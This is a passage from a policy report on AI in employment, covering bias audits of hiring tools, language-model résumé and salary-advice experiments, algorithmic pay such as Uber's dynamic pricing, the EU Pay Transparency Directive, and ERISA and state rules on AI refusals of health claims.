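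The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It therefore still relied mainly on complaints from applicants, who may not know that a tool scored them.

The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. It has also warned companies about algorithms that harm workers. The law firm reports no case under Local Law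 144, but the new division has the skills that the comptroller found the department was not using. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, but the definition that lets employers place themselves outside Local Law 144 has not changed.

### Testing language models with matched résumés

A matched-résumé experiment can test a hiring tool for discrimination without the many applicants and demographic data that an audit of real decisions needs. The tester gives the tool the same résumé several times, changing only the name or another sign of race or sex, and compares the results. Because nothing else differs, any consistent gap comes from the changed detail.

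Experiments have produced conflicting results about which groups language models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11 percent. These figures do not measure how large the gaps were.

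Chat models have mostly favoured women, but the results on race conflict. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores than similarly qualified white men. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off. Karvonen and Marks's experiment, described earlier, found the opposite on race, with gaps of up to 12 percent. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which used applications for teaching jobs, found moderate disparities by race and gender.

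Differences in the task explain some of the conflict. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a male name and one with a female name. All 22 chose the woman more often, in about 57 percent of decisions overall. When the models rated each résumé alone, the difference was negligible. Most of them also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate removed the bias in simple tests but did not once they added realistic details about the company. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender worked better and kept the gaps below 2.5 percent.

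An employer learns little about its own tool from a published finding that language models favour one group. Vendors now sell newer models than those in the published experiments, and the newer models' biases may differ in size and direction. The employer has to test its tool with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs, and repeat the test after each update.

The ratio between two groups' selection rates also depends on how selective the employer is. A difference of 3 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.9 if the tool selects 30 percent of the favoured group, but 0.7 if it selects 10 percent. At selection rates of 30 and 28 percent, an employer would need about 8,000 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap in its real decisions. The employer can run that many matched résumés through a language model in a day.

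The experiments detect a reaction to a name but not a rule that harms one group through a real difference between résumés, such as a penalty for career breaks. An employer needs tests for both.

### Who may audit

New York City disqualifies auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who have a financial interest in either. The city does not license or approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A vendor may hire an independent auditor for its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

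Auditors often find access harder to obtain than independence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that firms that build recruitment tools on another company's model may lack the technical information they need to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. An auditor hired by the employer is even further removed from that information. Outcome tests and matched résumés still work, because they need only the tool's inputs and outputs.

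California will be stricter about who may audit. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), which became law in September, requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they could not assess and any material gaps in their access, and they must keep their evidence for ten years.

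An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final text forbids them only from seeking or accepting one while they take part in the audit. Licensed accountants who follow their professional standards count as meeting the independence and reporting rules, and their licensing board handles complaints about them. Registration is not a state endorsement, and the law lets auditors accept reasonable fees from the companies they examine.

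The registry may not cover many bias audits, because a covered audit examines controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and California does not require employers to test their tools for bias. An auditor could argue that a voluntary test is not covered. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), regards the Californian legislation as groundwork for future audit mandates.

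### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department issued a rule that December ending disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also removed its AI guidance that year.

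Title VII has not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so workers and applicants can still sue. Evidence is hard for them to find, because a rejected applicant usually knows only about their own rejection and, unlike the commission, cannot demand an employer's records of thousands of others before suing.

Some states, including Illinois, have moved the other way. New York amended its Human Rights Law on 19 December 2025 to expressly recognise disparate-impact claims. A New York City employer that publishes a poor ratio and keeps using the tool could therefore face a state claim in which its own audit is evidence.

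### Test results as evidence

California's civil rights regulations make anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims and defences. A court can consider how recent, broad and sound the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. It can also consider a lack of testing. Connecticut's SB 5, which National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* dates to 1 October 2026, similarly makes testing part of the evidence in discrimination cases, but neither state treats a good test as complete protection.

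Testing helps an employer only if it acts on the results. An employer that found a ratio of 0.67 in March and was still using the same cut-off in December has a record showing that it knew about the problem. DLA Piper suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which keeps the findings confidential. This helps find mistakes, but an employer generally cannot keep a test secret and also rely on it in court.

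An employer can also break the law in how it corrects a disparity. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion test after seeing that white candidates had done better, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results. Changing the tool for everyone before the next round is safer.

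In the worked case, the employer might discover that the screener penalises gaps in employment. It could remove that factor and rerun the same 400 applications. If the new version selects 58 men and 54 women, the ratio rises to 0.93. If those candidates are as well qualified as the original hundred, the employer has found the less discriminatory alternative that an applicant could otherwise have used against it in court.

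## Using AI to set or recommend pay

A pay tool usually gives everyone something, so any discrimination lies in small differences between the amounts. An auditor would miss these differences by comparing selection rates, a method that works for résumé screeners because they accept or reject people. The differences also last, because next year's raise is a percentage of this year's salary.

Employers get pay figures from four kinds of system.

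| System | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-pricing tool | Pay data from many employers; the job's title, level and location | A salary range for the job | When matching the job to the vendor's description and choosing a point in the range |
| Raise and bonus model | Ratings, current pay, length of service, budget, sometimes a predicted risk of quitting | A percentage or sum for each employee | When choosing the inputs, checking the whole round or changing one figure |
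| Language model asked for an offer | Whatever the user types, often a CV | A figure with reasons | Before asking, by fixing a range; afterwards, by comparing colleagues' pay |
| Platform pay algorithm | Place, time, demand, likely cancellations and undisclosed factors | A price for one task | When designing the rules; the worker can only accept or refuse |

In market pricing, the most important human choice is which benchmark to match a job to before its pay is calculated. Suppose a vendor lists a median of $52,000 for a level 2 payroll specialist and $60,000 for level 3. If the personnel office picks level 2 because of a job's title, although its duties fit level 3, everyone in that job will earn too little by the firm's own standard. A manager who reviews individual salaries will see nothing unusual. Employers also face legal risk if they pool current pay data with rivals. US antitrust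 agencies warned in January 2025 that sharing such data through a common algorithm can break the law.

Many raise models are simple grids that combine a performance rating with the employee's position in the salary range. Others predict who is likely to quit and direct money to those people. Such a model can give a smaller raise to someone who does equally good work but cannot easily leave, for example because their visa depends on the job. Most firms fix the total budget for raises, so a manager who wants to give a payroll clerk another 1.5 percent may have to take it from a colleague, a trade-off that someone reviewing a fraud flag does not face.

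In many workplaces, several connected programs affect pay, though nobody would call any one of them a pay algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how monitoring data affect wages. Timekeeping or productivity software records an event, the payroll system imports the record, and a rule or model uses it to calculate pay. A worker who clocks in late could lose an attendance bonus this way without anyone having recommended it. Outside firms sometimes also supply "reliability" scores that affect hours or pay.

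### What language models advise men and women to ask for

A language model's salary figure depends partly on who seems to be asking. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), researchers asked four versions of ChatGPT for an opening offer, sometimes as the new employee and sometimes as the employer. The median figure was $7,500 to $25,000 higher when they asked as the employee, depending on the version. A recruiter and a candidate who both consult a chatbot may therefore each believe the market supports their side.

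*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) found a consistent gender gap in the pay advice of newer models. The researchers first sent 6,000 open-ended questions from imaginary managers and consultants who stated their gender, and the amounts recommended to men were on average $2,408 higher. They then sent 80,000 requests to four models, keeping the qualifications and job the same and signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models advised men to ask for more than women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The average gap was $5,820, but the researchers put little weight on it because it depends on which models are included.

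The models also gave men and women different priorities. When they ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, the odds of giving parental leave a higher priority were 2.26 times as high for women as for men, and the odds for stock options were 0.61 times as high. No prompt mentioned children or preferences. For the study, 500 American adults rated how strongly each item belonged to a breadwinner's or a caregiver's role, and the gender differences in the models' rankings followed those ratings (a correlation of −0.71).

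Born and colleagues regard it as discrimination to apply women's average preferences to a person who has expressed none, though they accept that such averages may exist. The defence that the models are predicting what women want on average is even weaker for the salary figures, since few candidates would rather have less money for the same job.

The experiment did not test whether candidates follow the advice, and it covered only American jobs and names that sound white. Because it tested advice to candidates, an employer cannot infer from it what offer the same model would suggest. The employer can test this with the matched résumés described earlier. A vendor's general bias test is a poor substitute. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a user's stated identity barely affected models' scores on knowledge questions but clearly affected their salary advice for specialists in Denver.

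Employers can use a language model more safely by asking it about the job, leaving out the candidate's name and pronouns, and setting the salary range before anyone reads the answer.

### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Platforms have gone furthest in letting software set pay. *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), a report by the TUC, the British federation of trade unions, uses "dynamic pay" to mean variable and possibly personalised pay that an algorithm sets for each task. Two workers may receive different sums for the same job, as the trade news site TaxiPoint explains. The TUC report's accounts from 11 workers illustrate the effects of dynamic pay but cannot show how common they are.

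The best figures come from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. From 2023 it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it does not disclose. The table compares the drivers' position before and after the change. The hourly figures are adjusted for inflation but leave out the drivers' own costs, such as fuel and insurance.

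| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, counting only pick-ups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Uber's share of the fare for the median driver | 25 percent | 29 percent |

Uber drivers' hourly pay fell by 14 percent if waiting time is counted as work, which a British employment tribunal held it to be, but by only 3 percent if just the time spent on jobs is counted. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits. Uber does not pay drivers to wait, so extra drivers cost it little. But the waits may have grown because more people signed up to drive rather than because of the pricing algorithm. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the algorithm's effect from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

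Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The drivers had volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so people with grievances may be overrepresented.

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some claims "totally false". It said drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that the average share it keeps over a week has been stable for several years. The study's average supports the last point. But if Uber keeps 35, 30 and 10 percent of three fares, its average share is 25 percent even though it took more than that from two of the three drivers. The researchers found that Uber tended to keep a larger share of the more expensive fares, and that drivers earned less per minute on those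 trips.

Drivers' experience also became less useful for predicting their pay for a while. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. The model explained 84 percent of the variation in 2022 pay using 2021 trips, but its predictions of 2023 pay from 2022 trips were much worse than guessing the average. It explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024 pay using 2023 trips, so drivers can probably learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it.

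The study was possible only because the drivers used their right under data protection law to request their records. Uber's files had no trip numbers linking fares to payments, so the researchers had to match them by time. For a year from February 2022, the fare field did not show what the passenger had paid, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share. A regulator who asks a platform for pay data should therefore ask whether and how the meaning of each field has changed.

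Because nobody can usefully review millions of prices one at a time, reviewers have to examine the pricing rules and their results across many drivers, and check individual prices on request. The rights in the EU's Platform Work Directive expressly cover the pricing of individual tasks, though few countries have written the directive into law.

### Laws on pay set from personal data

Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's privacy regulations both name compensation among the decisions they cover, so a pay tool that meets their reliance thresholds triggers the duties described earlier. California's SB 947, as enacted, covers only discipline and dismissal. A pay cut imposed as a punishment presumably counts as discipline, but a small raise does not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier attempt, SB 7, in October 2025 because he found its notice requirements too broad, according to National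 Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026). SB 947 also has an exception for gig workers, according to National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* (2026), so it does not help the people whose pay is most often set by software.

Several states have considered banning certain pay algorithms outright, and Colorado came closest. Its HB 26-1210 would have barred companies from setting an individual's wage with an algorithm that analyses "surveillance data", meaning data from observing or drawing inferences about a person's characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. According to Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), an employer could still have paid people differently if two conditions held:

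- it relied solely on data about the worker that were directly related to seniority or to the tasks the job required
- it told workers which data the algorithm considered, and how

A model that gives bigger raises to people who seem likely to quit would have failed the first condition. Employers would also have had to let workers see and challenge the data.

The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026. The legislature's online summary still describes the bill "as enacted", even though it did not become law. Most of the objections reported in Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (2026) concerned the bill's other half, on consumer prices, which Polis feared would threaten ordinary discounts. On wages, he argued that SB 26-189 already gives workers more transparency when an automated tool leads to an unfair wage.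 That law requires notices and reasons but does not limit which data an employer may use to set pay. It also does not protect independent contractors, and American platforms usually classify their drivers as contractors.

In New York, S9132 would forbid employers to combine a "wage-fixing algorithm" with personal or behavioural data to set or recommend pay. BillTrack50's *NY S09132* (2026) lists it as introduced on 5 February 2026 and in committee. The text published by the New York State Senate defines the algorithm as any computational process that implements a set of rules. That seems to cover even an ordinary spreadsheet formula, so the bill's scope would depend almost entirely on what counts as personal data. LexBlog noted that Minnesota legislators introduced a similar bill, HF 4131. No state appears to have enacted a general ban on setting pay from personal data.

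Colorado has a narrower transparency law for ride-hailing. It requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it, according to Binns and colleagues.

### What the Pay Transparency Directive demands

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to justify differences between women's and men's pay, regardless of how they set pay. It does not specify which software they may use.

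*Deși termenul stabilit de UE a expirat, doar 7 state au implementat* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that by early November 2026, five months after the deadline, the directive's rules were in force in Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia, and Estonia and Poland had adopted part of them. Romania's Senate had rejected the bill to implement them and sent it to the lower house. Accounts of Sweden's position conflict. Mondaq's *Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) said in September that Sweden had formally confirmed it would not adopt the rules, while the salary-data company TalentUp, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Slow progress on equal pay rules leaves Cyprus employees in uncertainty* (2026), said Sweden had asked the EU to renegotiate them.

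The directive already affects employers in countries that missed the deadline, such as Germany. Its precise provisions bind public employers there directly, and courts judging private employers must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), concludes that pay systems in Germany must already meet the directive's objective and gender-neutral criteria.

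Under the directive, an employer must tell workers which criteria it uses to set pay. The criteria must include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and any other factors relevant to the job. Workers can ask for the average pay, by sex, of colleagues who do the same work or work of equal value, and the employer has two months to answer. The employer must tell applicants the salary or range before the interview and may not ask what they earned before, so a tool that recommends offers cannot rely on previous salary.

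Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first reports on the gender pay gap by June 2027. After that, those with 250 or more report every year, and those with 150 to 249 every three years. Firms with 100 to 149 workers start in 2031. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives if a report shows a gap of at least 5 percent in average pay within a category of workers, and the employer neither justifies the gap by objective criteria nor corrects it within six months. The assessment covers the causes of the gap and whether people who returned from parental leave missed the raises that colleagues got while they were away, as happened with the payroll clerk's tool.

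### When nobody can state the criteria

With some machine-learning models, neither the employer nor the vendor can state the criteria. Listing the model's inputs does not justify a pay gap, because the employer has to show that legitimate criteria produced it.

In 1989 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an opaque pay system at the Danish company Danfoss. Workers in the same grade received individual supplements but could not tell how the company had worked them out, and women earned about 7 percent less than men on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that set pay with an unexplainable AI model would have the same burden of proof if its pay data showed such a gap.

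*Danfoss* also limits which criteria an employer can use to justify pay differences. An employer may reward adaptability to variable hours or places of work only if it shows that this matters for the worker's specific tasks, because the criterion can disadvantage people with family duties. The Court reasoned that if a criterion such as quality of work systematically disadvantages women, the employer must have misapplied it, since women's work is not generally worse than men's. By the same reasoning, an employer cannot defend a pay gap merely by pointing out that an automated performance tool scored women lower.

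An employer can test its model by writing a plain formula that uses only the criteria it is willing to publish and checking how well the formula reproduces the model's recommendations. If the match is close, the employer could set pay with the formula instead of the model. If it is poor, the employer cannot use those criteria to justify any pay differences between men and women that the formula doesn't account for. Managers' judgments are often no easier to explain than a model's, as vendors may point out, but the directive applies to managers' unexplained judgments too.

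Market-pricing tools have a related problem, because market rates include any existing underpayment of jobs done mostly by women. In *Enderby* (1993), the Court accepted that a shortage of candidates could justify paying one job more than another of equal value, but only for the part of the difference that the shortage explained. The Czech government's bill is stricter. Its explanatory memorandum rules out deriving a job's value from its market price, according to *Transparentnost odměňování v EU* (2026) in the Czech finance magazine CFOtrends. If the bill passes in that form, a Czech employer will need its own evaluation of each job and will not be able to defend a lower salary by citing a benchmark alone.

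### How three ordinary pay rounds produce a 5 percent gap

Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women in one job category. The men earn €50,000 on average and the women €48,000, or 96 percent as much. Starting in January 2027, an AI system recommends each person's annual raise. The raises average 3.0 percent for men and 2.6 percent for women, and managers approve them all.

| | Men's average pay | Women's average pay | Gap |
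|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | €50,000 | €48,000 | 4.0 percent |
| After the 2027 round | €51,500 | €49,248 | 4.4 percent |
| After the 2028 round | €53,045 | €50,528 | 4.7 percent |
| After the 2029 round | €54,636 | €51,842 | 5.1 percent |

Each round multiplies the ratio of women's to men's pay by 1.026 ÷ 1.030, or about 0.996, so the gap grows by less than 0.4 percentage points a year.

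The cause is one input, a count of how often each person answers messages in the evening. The system recommends one percentage point less for people who rarely do, which affects 60 of the women and 20 of the men. Without that input, both groups would average 3.2 percent.

A manager who reviews ten people sees raises between 1 and 5 percent, so a woman's 2.2 percent does not stand out. The manager could catch the problem if the screen showed the reason for each figure, because someone who knows the job would ask why evening messages matter. A personnel officer could catch it without any reasons by comparing the average raises for men and women before the first round became final. Giving the women the men's 3.0 percent at that point would have cost €192 each. After three rounds, restoring the original 4 percent pay gap would cost €609 a year for each woman, and closing the gap entirely would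 cost €2,794.

An audit trail of the kind described earlier would show that the proposed and approved raises match, so the difference came from the tool, not the managers. The company could then rerun all 200 cases without the evening messages and see the averages become equal.

An auditor who applied the methods used for hiring could miss the gap. Everyone received a raise, so the impact ratio is 1, and even the ratio of the average raises, 2.6 to 3.0, is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. Testing the difference between the averages works better. If individual raises have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 100 is 0.14 points. The gap of 0.4 points is then 2.8 standard errors, and an auditor could detect it in 2027. With 20 men and 20 women, it would be only 1.3 standard errors, so the auditor of a small category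 has to combine several rounds of raises. The audit should also cover salaries, because a tool that gave everyone exactly 3 percent would show no gap in raises but would keep the original 4 percent gap in salaries indefinitely.

The directive's own trigger comes last. A company with 250 or more workers would report 4.4 percent in June 2028 and 4.7 percent in June 2029, which would at least show the trend. A company with 200 workers would report 4.0 percent in June 2027 and would not report again until June 2030, when its figure would be 5.1 percent.

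The company could then avoid the joint assessment cheaply, since raising each woman's pay by about €63 a year would bring the gap just under 5 percent. But the 5 percent threshold applies only to the compulsory assessment, not to the right to equal pay, so a woman in this category could have brought a claim over a 4 percent gap. To defend the evening-message rule, the company would have to show that the job requires evening work. If it does, an on-call supplement with published terms would be much easier to justify than the rule.

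## Using AI on benefit claims and leave requests

Employers usually set pay themselves but often leave decisions about health care, disability payments, pensions and leave to an insurer or outside administrator. These organisations use software to enrol people and check their eligibility, decide claims, and answer employees' questions. US law imposes strict duties on claim decisions and much lighter ones on the other tasks.

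### Eligibility checks and chatbots

Suppose an eligibility program removes an employee's daughter from the health plan because it cannot match her birth certificate to the enrolment form. A plan that refuses a claim must give reasons and allow an appeal, but according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs*, this rule covers eligibility questions only when they are part of a claim. The employee may get no formal explanation or chance to appeal until the plan refuses to pay for his daughter's treatment. An employer can prevent this delay by having a person check each removal and write to the employee before it takes effect.

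Chatbots now handle many questions about coverage. Cigna Healthcare (2026) offers its members "AI-powered guidance", and vendors sell tools that write plan summaries and FAQs. The law firm Haynes Boone warns in *AI-Generated SPDs* (2026) that the plan administrator remains responsible for legally required documents, regardless of who or what drafted them.

An employee who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer is in a weak position, because American courts generally enforce the plan's written terms. If the chatbot wrongly tells an employee that the plan covers an operation, the employee may have to pay the bill. In *Varity v. Howe* (1996), the Supreme Court held an employer liable for deliberately misleading workers about their benefits, but liability for an unintentional chatbot error is harder to establish. A chatbot should therefore quote the plan's wording and pass any question about an individual's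 coverage to a person.

Some messages to a chatbot may also trigger a legal deadline. If an employee names a specific condition and a specific treatment that needs prior approval, but does not file the request properly, the plan must explain the correct procedure within five days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent. This duty applies when the message reaches a person or unit that customarily handles benefits. An employer could argue that a chatbot is neither, but forwarding the message to one is safer.

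### What a plan must do with a claim

ERISA, the federal law on benefit plans, covers most plans of private employers. The Department of Labor's *Claims Procedure for Plans Providing Disability Benefits* (2016) dates the first regulation on claims to 1977. The current version, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, is online as eCFR's *Claims procedure* and sets these limits for a plan with one level of appeal:

| Type of claim | First decision | Worker's time to appeal | Decision on appeal |
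|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent health care | 72 hours | 180 days | 72 hours |
| Health care that needs prior approval | 15 days, plus 15 | 180 days | 30 days |
| Health care already received | 30 days, plus 15 | 180 days | 60 days |
| Disability | 45 days, plus up to 60 | 180 days | 45 days, plus 45 |
| Retirement and most others | 90 days, plus 90 | 60 days | 60 days, plus 60 |

The first period for deciding a claim starts when the worker files it, even if papers are missing, so marking the claim "incomplete" in software does not pause the period. To get more time, the plan must send an extension notice. For health and disability claims, the notice must specify the missing information and give the worker at least 45 days to supply it.

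A written refusal must state the specific reasons, the plan provisions behind them, any further material the worker needs to supply, and how to appeal. If a health plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or "similar criterion", it must disclose the criterion or offer a free copy. A tool's cut-off score plausibly counts as such a criterion. For refusals based on medical necessity, the plan must explain, or offer to explain, the clinical judgment as it applies to the patient's own circumstances, and a score that only compares the patient with thousands of others does not do this.

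The worker can also demand, free of charge, every document the plan generated while making the decision, including any it did not rely on. That should include an AI tool's output, even if the plan says a doctor ignored it.

The regulation is strictest on appeals. For health and disability claims, the reviewer must give no deference to the first decision and can be neither the person who made it nor that person's subordinate. If the refusal involved a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional who had no part in the first decision. Before refusing a disability appeal, the plan must show the worker any new evidence or reason in time for the worker to respond. For disability claims, the plan also may not hire, pay or promote claims staff according to how likely they are to support refusals.

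Most of the AI laws described earlier require less than ERISA's claims regulation does. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires a review only where it is commercially reasonable, while ERISA plans must offer an appeal whatever it costs. California's SB 947 sets no qualifications for the person who checks a dismissal. The independence test that Colorado's Department of Law drafted in August 2026 closely resembles one that has been in the ERISA regulation since 2000.

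The regulation is much weaker on the first decision because it does not specify who must make it. Software may therefore deny a claim without human involvement if the notice is adequate and on time, and the plan need not disclose that it used AI. Plans do need safeguards to verify that they treat similar claimants consistently, which gives an auditor some basis for asking how a tool performs. On appeal, the ban on consulting the same expert twice applies to people, and the regulation does not expressly stop the second reviewer from using the same software.

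Workers who lose their appeal can sue. But many plans reserve discretion to interpret their own terms, and courts then generally defer to the plan's decision unless it is unreasonable. A disability plan loses this deference if it violates the claims procedure in more than a trivial way.

### One refused operation, step by step

Suppose a warehouse worker needs knee surgery. His employer pays for health care from its own funds and hires a claims administrator to run the plan. The plan's guideline requires six weeks of physical therapy before surgery. The worker completed the therapy but paid for it himself, so the administrator has no record of it, and its AI tool flags the request as not medically necessary. The last steps in the table come from the 2010 Affordable Care Act's separate rules on outside review.

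| Date in 2027 | Event | Person responsible | Document due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The plan receives the surgeon's request | Plan administrator | Record of the time of receipt |
| 2 March | The tool flags the request | Claims administrator's medical-review manager | Log entry with the output, the data and the version |
| 12 March (limit: 16 March) | The worker receives a refusal | Plan administrator | Notice with the reason, the guideline, the missing evidence and the appeal procedure |
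| 19 March | The worker asks for his file | Plan administrator | Free copies, including the tool's output |
| 5 April (limit: 8 September) | The worker appeals | Worker | Appeal letter and the therapist's records |
| 19 April | The reviewer finds a new reason to refuse: the records do not describe the exercises | Named fiduciary | The new reason, in time for the worker to answer |
| 3 May (limit: 5 May) | The reviewer refuses the appeal after consulting a new orthopaedic surgeon | Named fiduciary | Decision with reasons and the right to outside review and to sue |
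| 10 May (limit: 3 September) | The worker requests outside review | Worker | Request form |
| 2 July | An independent review organisation approves the surgery | Independent review organisation | Written decision that binds the plan |

The named fiduciary is the person or body that the plan's documents make responsible for appeals. Health plans, too, must disclose new evidence and reasons and offer outside review, according to a federal notice published by Tax Notes. The organisation in this example received the request on 18 May and had 45 days to decide.

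The worker waited four months for his operation, although one phone call to the surgeon on 2 March could have settled the claim. The notice matters most here because it affects what he sends with his appeal. If the plan tells him it has no record of therapy, he knows what to send. If it gives only "not medically necessary" as the reason, he will probably argue about his knee and leave out the therapy receipts. If the plan had missed its 16 March deadline, he could have gone to court without appealing. If the surgery had been urgent, the plan would have had 72 hours to decide the claim and another 72 hours to decide any appeal.

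### States that require a clinician to refuse

Several states have begun to regulate the first decision. California went first with SB 1120, which applies to health insurers and took effect in January 2025. Under State of California's *California SB 1120* (2024), only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may refuse care as not medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on these grounds or base its determination solely on data about groups.

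An insurer can automate approvals because these limits don't apply to them. The word "delay" is harder to apply, because a tool that approves one request at once and sends another to a doctor's queue has arguably delayed the second. The insurer's deadlines reduce this problem, since it normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious threat. If it refuses a request, it must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional who refused it.

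Four states passed related laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's does not depend on whether the insurer uses AI. As the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Update* explains, it simply requires the medical director to review each such refusal individually. In the first months of 2026, legislators in 43 states introduced more than 240 bills on AI in health care, Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists the laws on insurers' decisions that passed, six of which concern refusals of care:

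| Law | Limit on refusals | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | Only a licensed professional may refuse on medical necessity | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | AI may do the first review but cannot be the sole basis for a refusal | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | AI alone cannot make the decision; insurers must disclose its use | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | No refusal on AI output alone without a qualified professional's review | 1 January 2027 |
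| Georgia SB 444 | Decisions cannot rest solely on AI or other software | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | Reviewers must use independent medical judgment; insurers must disclose AI use | 1 January 2027 |

As with the GDPR, a ban on refusals based "solely" on AI leaves room to argue that a doctor clicking to approve the refusal is enough human involvement. Iowa closes part of that gap by requiring a qualified reviewer to make the refusal, according to National Law Review. Colorado's HB 26-1139 requires a competent clinician to review and approve the refusal, and insurers must explain their human oversight and audit records to the regulator. Washington will collect annual figures on AI-aided refusals, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. These figures could help outsiders see whether clinicians ever disagree with the tool.

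These laws do little for most American employees with health insurance through work. States can regulate the insurance policies that employers buy, but ERISA usually shields plans that private employers fund themselves from state regulation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal vs. state AI rules*. In 2025, 67 percent of covered workers were in self-funded plans, and 80 percent at firms with 200 or more workers, according to KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey 2025 Annual Survey Summary of Findings* (2025). Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that this makes the laws' effect uncertain. The warehouse worker could not have relied on SB 1120 even in California. The Trump administration has also proposed a federal policy that would override many state AI laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*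 (2026).

Colorado's general AI law, SB 26-189, adds little for health claims. It exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the health-privacy law, which include most employers' health plans. The Colorado General Assembly extended that exemption to firms that provide services to these organisations. Mondaq reports that the state's October draft rules presumed human review was reasonable if a decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as medical care, but few health-plan members could benefit from this presumption.

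Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover employment decisions, so a hospital that uses AI to hire nurses must comply. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado’s Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit against SB 26-189 does not affect HB 26-1139.

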